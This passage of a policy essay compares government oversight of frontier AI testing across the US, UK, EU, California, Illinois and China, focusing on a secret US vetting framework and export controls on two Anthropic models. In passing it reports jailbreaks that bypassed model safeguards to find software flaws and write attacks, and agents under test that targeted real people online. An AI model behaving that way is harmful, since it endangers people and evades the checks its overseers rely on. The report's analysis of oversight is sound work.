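The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main specialist in testing frontier models. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is part of NIST, whose director is among the officials the agencies must consult. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover every frontier company or require the results to be public.

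The NSA is a sensible choice to judge hacking ability, because it employs some of the world's best hackers. The order leaves out biological risks and a model's own tendencies, which the NSA would be a less obvious choice to judge.

### A framework that only participants can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with invited companies. The White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

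Secrecy is ill-suited to a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concerns that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report that the vetting policy would not apply to open models at all.

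If so, the policy exempts the models for which testing before release matters most, since nobody can recall published weights. One possible defence is that open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones, but that gap may not last. Another is that the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open models would be unlikely to volunteer anyway, but that is no reason to exempt American companies.

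Several groups have tried to get the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it, while accepting that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes an earlier lawsuit, which the non-profit filed under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of participants and the legal basis for the scheme.

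On 30 October, the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

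- a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the scheme's legal authority;
- 28 messages, 46 pages in total, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The messages are the most revealing item. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, so companies apparently submitted possible customers and officials decided which of them could have the model. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, an average of one every three days. The earliest came more than five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing customers before they had settled the rules.

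The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the names of the partners, since a foreign spy would want to know which companies hold an unreleased model. It is less plausible for all seven pages of the framework, which include the parts that explain how a company applies. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

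### How the Commerce Department restricted two models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export certain technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. It has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

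The letter to Anthropic covered the Mythos and Fable models, including Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It required a licence before any foreign national could use them, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides described the problem differently. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and have the model find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed both the problem and Anthropic's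 response to it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI, another part of the department, handled assessment (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

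Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the letter. A jailbreak alone had not previously been enough to stop a release. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours, and OpenAI launched the model anyway. The Anthropic models may well have been much more dangerous once jailbroken, but the government has not shown how it set the threshold.

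On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 and foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners to work with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after about two and a half weeks of negotiations in all, citing a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

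#### Did the department have the power?

Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls the legal theory novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that power.

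The letter's scope is another weakness. One of the two provisions it cites covers the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities support that concern but knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in the world.

A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The courts may never settle the question, because the department has withdrawn the controls.

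### Is this licensing in practice?

The administration says the order does not create a mandatory approval system for AI models, citing its text. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, said that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also read the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but added that the government's benchmark could support a mandatory system later.

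Sacks overstates what the clause does. Some other law may authorise licensing even if the order doesn't, and section 5 preserves every power departments already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on the disclaimer in court.

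The critics come from different political camps. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June 2026, reaches a similar verdict, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. It concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one.

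Their second main example, after the Anthropic letter, is the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government requested. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, and Sam Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI launched the model the next day.

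The table compares an ordinary licensing system with the order and with what happened between June and November.

| In an ordinary licensing system | In the order | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must apply before release | No, the scheme is voluntary | No legal duty, but OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government first |
| The government can refuse | No | It asked OpenAI to limit the launch, and OpenAI agreed |
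| Releasing without approval brings a penalty | No | Commerce restricted two Anthropic models after their release |
| The conditions are public | The benchmarks are classified | The government withheld the framework |
| A rejected applicant can appeal | No procedure | A customer sued over the Anthropic letter |

The critics' strongest evidence comes from the administration. A congressman asked Kessler, the official who signs export licences, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the order. That gives companies good reason to volunteer.

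The administration also has a reasonable defence. It faced models with unusual hacking abilities, and no law had been written for them. It lifted the Anthropic controls in under three weeks and delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by only 13 days. The Center for American Progress itself says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. There is no public example of the government punishing a company for declining to submit a model under the finished framework. Anthropic is a poor example of defiance, since one member of the House committee praised its cooperation.

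On balance, the critics are right that the scheme is less voluntary than its name suggests. The government's power is closer to an informal veto than to "licensing", because a licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal. The veto's legal basis is doubtful, but companies have so far chosen not to challenge it. This power gives the government great influence over when a model comes out and who gets it first, but developers learn almost nothing from it about what adequate testing would be.

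An informal veto is also easy to abuse. Officials could delay a critic's model and let an ally's through, and outsiders couldn't compare the two decisions. The Center for American Progress imagines one political party becoming a trusted partner before an election while its rival doesn't. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Just Security reports that some people suspected the government had singled the company out. A published standard would have made that suspicion much easier to dismiss.

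Large developers may not mind the arrangement. Just Security argues that they can gain from informal dealings with the White House because, unlike smaller competitors, they have the access to shape its decisions. The three companies that commented on the draft framework knew months ago what other developers are still trying to find out. Developers also have commercial reasons to join. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts.

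### Britain tests by invitation

The UK government has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other, but no law entitles it to access them. Levi and colleagues consider UK AISI's role more institutionalised than the American scheme, though still voluntary. The institute chooses its own tests and has published detailed results on several models, including some findings that embarrassed the developers. It can't require a company to wait for the results before releasing a model, or to act on them.

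In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them. It reversed the request in October. The episode showed that British access depends on the company's home government as well as the company. If the US review had taken the full period in the order, UK AISI would have started testing only when the trusted partners were already receiving the models.

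There are reasons for such a request. Every additional organisation that holds a dangerous unreleased model adds a place it could leak from, and UK AISI had disclosed in August that agents it was testing had targeted real people on the internet. The Bletchley statement also directed governments to focus first on models developed in their own countries. But two teams usually find more problems than one, and UK AISI has tested for some, such as sabotage and cheating, that the American order doesn't cover. A British review that starts after the American one can still find these problems, but it leaves the company less time to fix them.

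In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British ministers might not learn that they have lost access until a model fails to arrive.

A statutory power would help only partly. Parliament could make access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain, but British law couldn't override any American law that forbade the company to share it. The voluntary arrangement also has advantages. Companies may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them, and they have given UK AISI deeper access than private evaluators usually get.

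*Guardrails for growth*, a committee's November report on gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, can press ministers to act, but it can't itself create a right of access.

### The European Union can demand a model

The EU's testing rules are the most clearly enforceable in court. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks. A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance.

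The duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

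Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Companies can challenge an EU fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose reading of the Act binds them and the Commission.

This gives the AI Office a chance to settle several of the disputes over testing. Under the Code, for example, at least 20 days of testing is appropriate in "most" cases, and a developer that allows only five will say that its case is an exception. If the AI Office ruled on that argument in a published decision, every developer would learn how it interprets "most", whereas a private decision would inform only the company involved.

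The Act doesn't require approval before release. A company can send its report when it releases the model, and officials may need weeks to read it. By then, copies of an open model will have spread too widely to recall. The Commission's powers also depend on the company wanting European customers, since a company that dislikes a decision could sell its model elsewhere.

A lack of expertise may constrain the AI Office more than the law does, as it did the Federal Aviation Administration with the Boeing 737 MAX. The office can hire outside experts, but there are few of them, and the best-known evaluators already work with the companies it would be checking.

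### California and Illinois

If California's attorney general sued a developer under SB 53, a judge might have to decide what the developer's own framework required. That ruling would be the first binding interpretation of such a document. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not led to such a ruling, so companies can still rely only on the opinions of watchdogs and their own lawyers.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits, so someone outside the company has to look at its safety practices even if no official suspects a violation. That is an advantage over a law that relies on complaints. An audit can reveal a habit of careless testing, but it will usually come too late to affect a particular launch. A company that released a model every 73 days, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would release five between annual audits.

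### China's filing system

China has required tests before release since August 2023, but mainly to address a different danger. Under its interim measures on generative AI, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

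The technical rules are far more exact than the Seoul commitments. Under a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, companies must maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The document lists 31 risks, including political content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of privacy or copyright.

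A Chinese developer therefore knows how many questions to ask and what score it needs, while an American one doesn't know what the NSA's benchmark contains. But the Chinese score mostly measures whether a model says something forbidden. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking, and a 90% pass mark would be useless for ruling out rare catastrophic failures. The system shows that a government can define adequate testing precisely, but that the value of a precise test still depends on what it measures.

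### Which powers does each government have?

No single government has all the powers that the promise to test seems to require. The table leaves out Illinois, whose audits are annual and not tied to a release.

| | Demand access to a model | Define adequate testing | Delay or stop a release | Make findings public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, access is voluntary | Sets a secret threshold for hacking ability only | By request, or through export controls of doubtful legality | Publishes some test results but withholds the framework |
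| United Kingdom | No | By example, through UK AISI's methods | No | Publishes some of UK AISI's results |
| European Union | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes, subject to the courts | Can restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk | Receives full reports, while the public may get a summary |
| California | No | No, companies write their own frameworks | No, but it can seek fines | Requires companies to publish summaries |
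| China | Through assessment and filing | Yes, mainly for content | Yes, for public services | Lists approved services but not full test results |

The United States can act fastest and has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but it has said the least about what testing it expects. The EU has set out its expectations most fully, though it will probably make decisions more slowly. A developer could satisfy both and still not have tested for everything UK AISI would look for.

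Governments can reduce these differences by agreeing on methods. The international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document in July 2026. Shared methods would let governments rely on each other's results, which would save evaluators time and mean fewer incompatible tests for companies. But the network can't force companies to provide models or member governments to follow its advice. The White House made its request about UK AISI only two months after the document was published.

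### What Congress could change

Several proposals in Congress would give American oversight a firmer legal basis. In July, the Congressional Research Service described two of them. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would cover transparency, assessments and security testing for frontier models. By August, members had introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

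The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight to a civilian-led system. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The NSA could still share its hacking expertise with such an agency, which could more easily publish its standards and also cover biological risks and models' own tendencies.

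The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic took a similar position on the day it disabled its models, writing that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

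Which bill Congress passes matters because some would expand the government's power over models without setting a standard for testing. The Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the Commerce Department's claim that it can control who uses a model over the internet. If Congress passed only that bill, the department could stop the next model with less risk of losing in court, but developers would still not know what tests might have prevented the department from stopping it.
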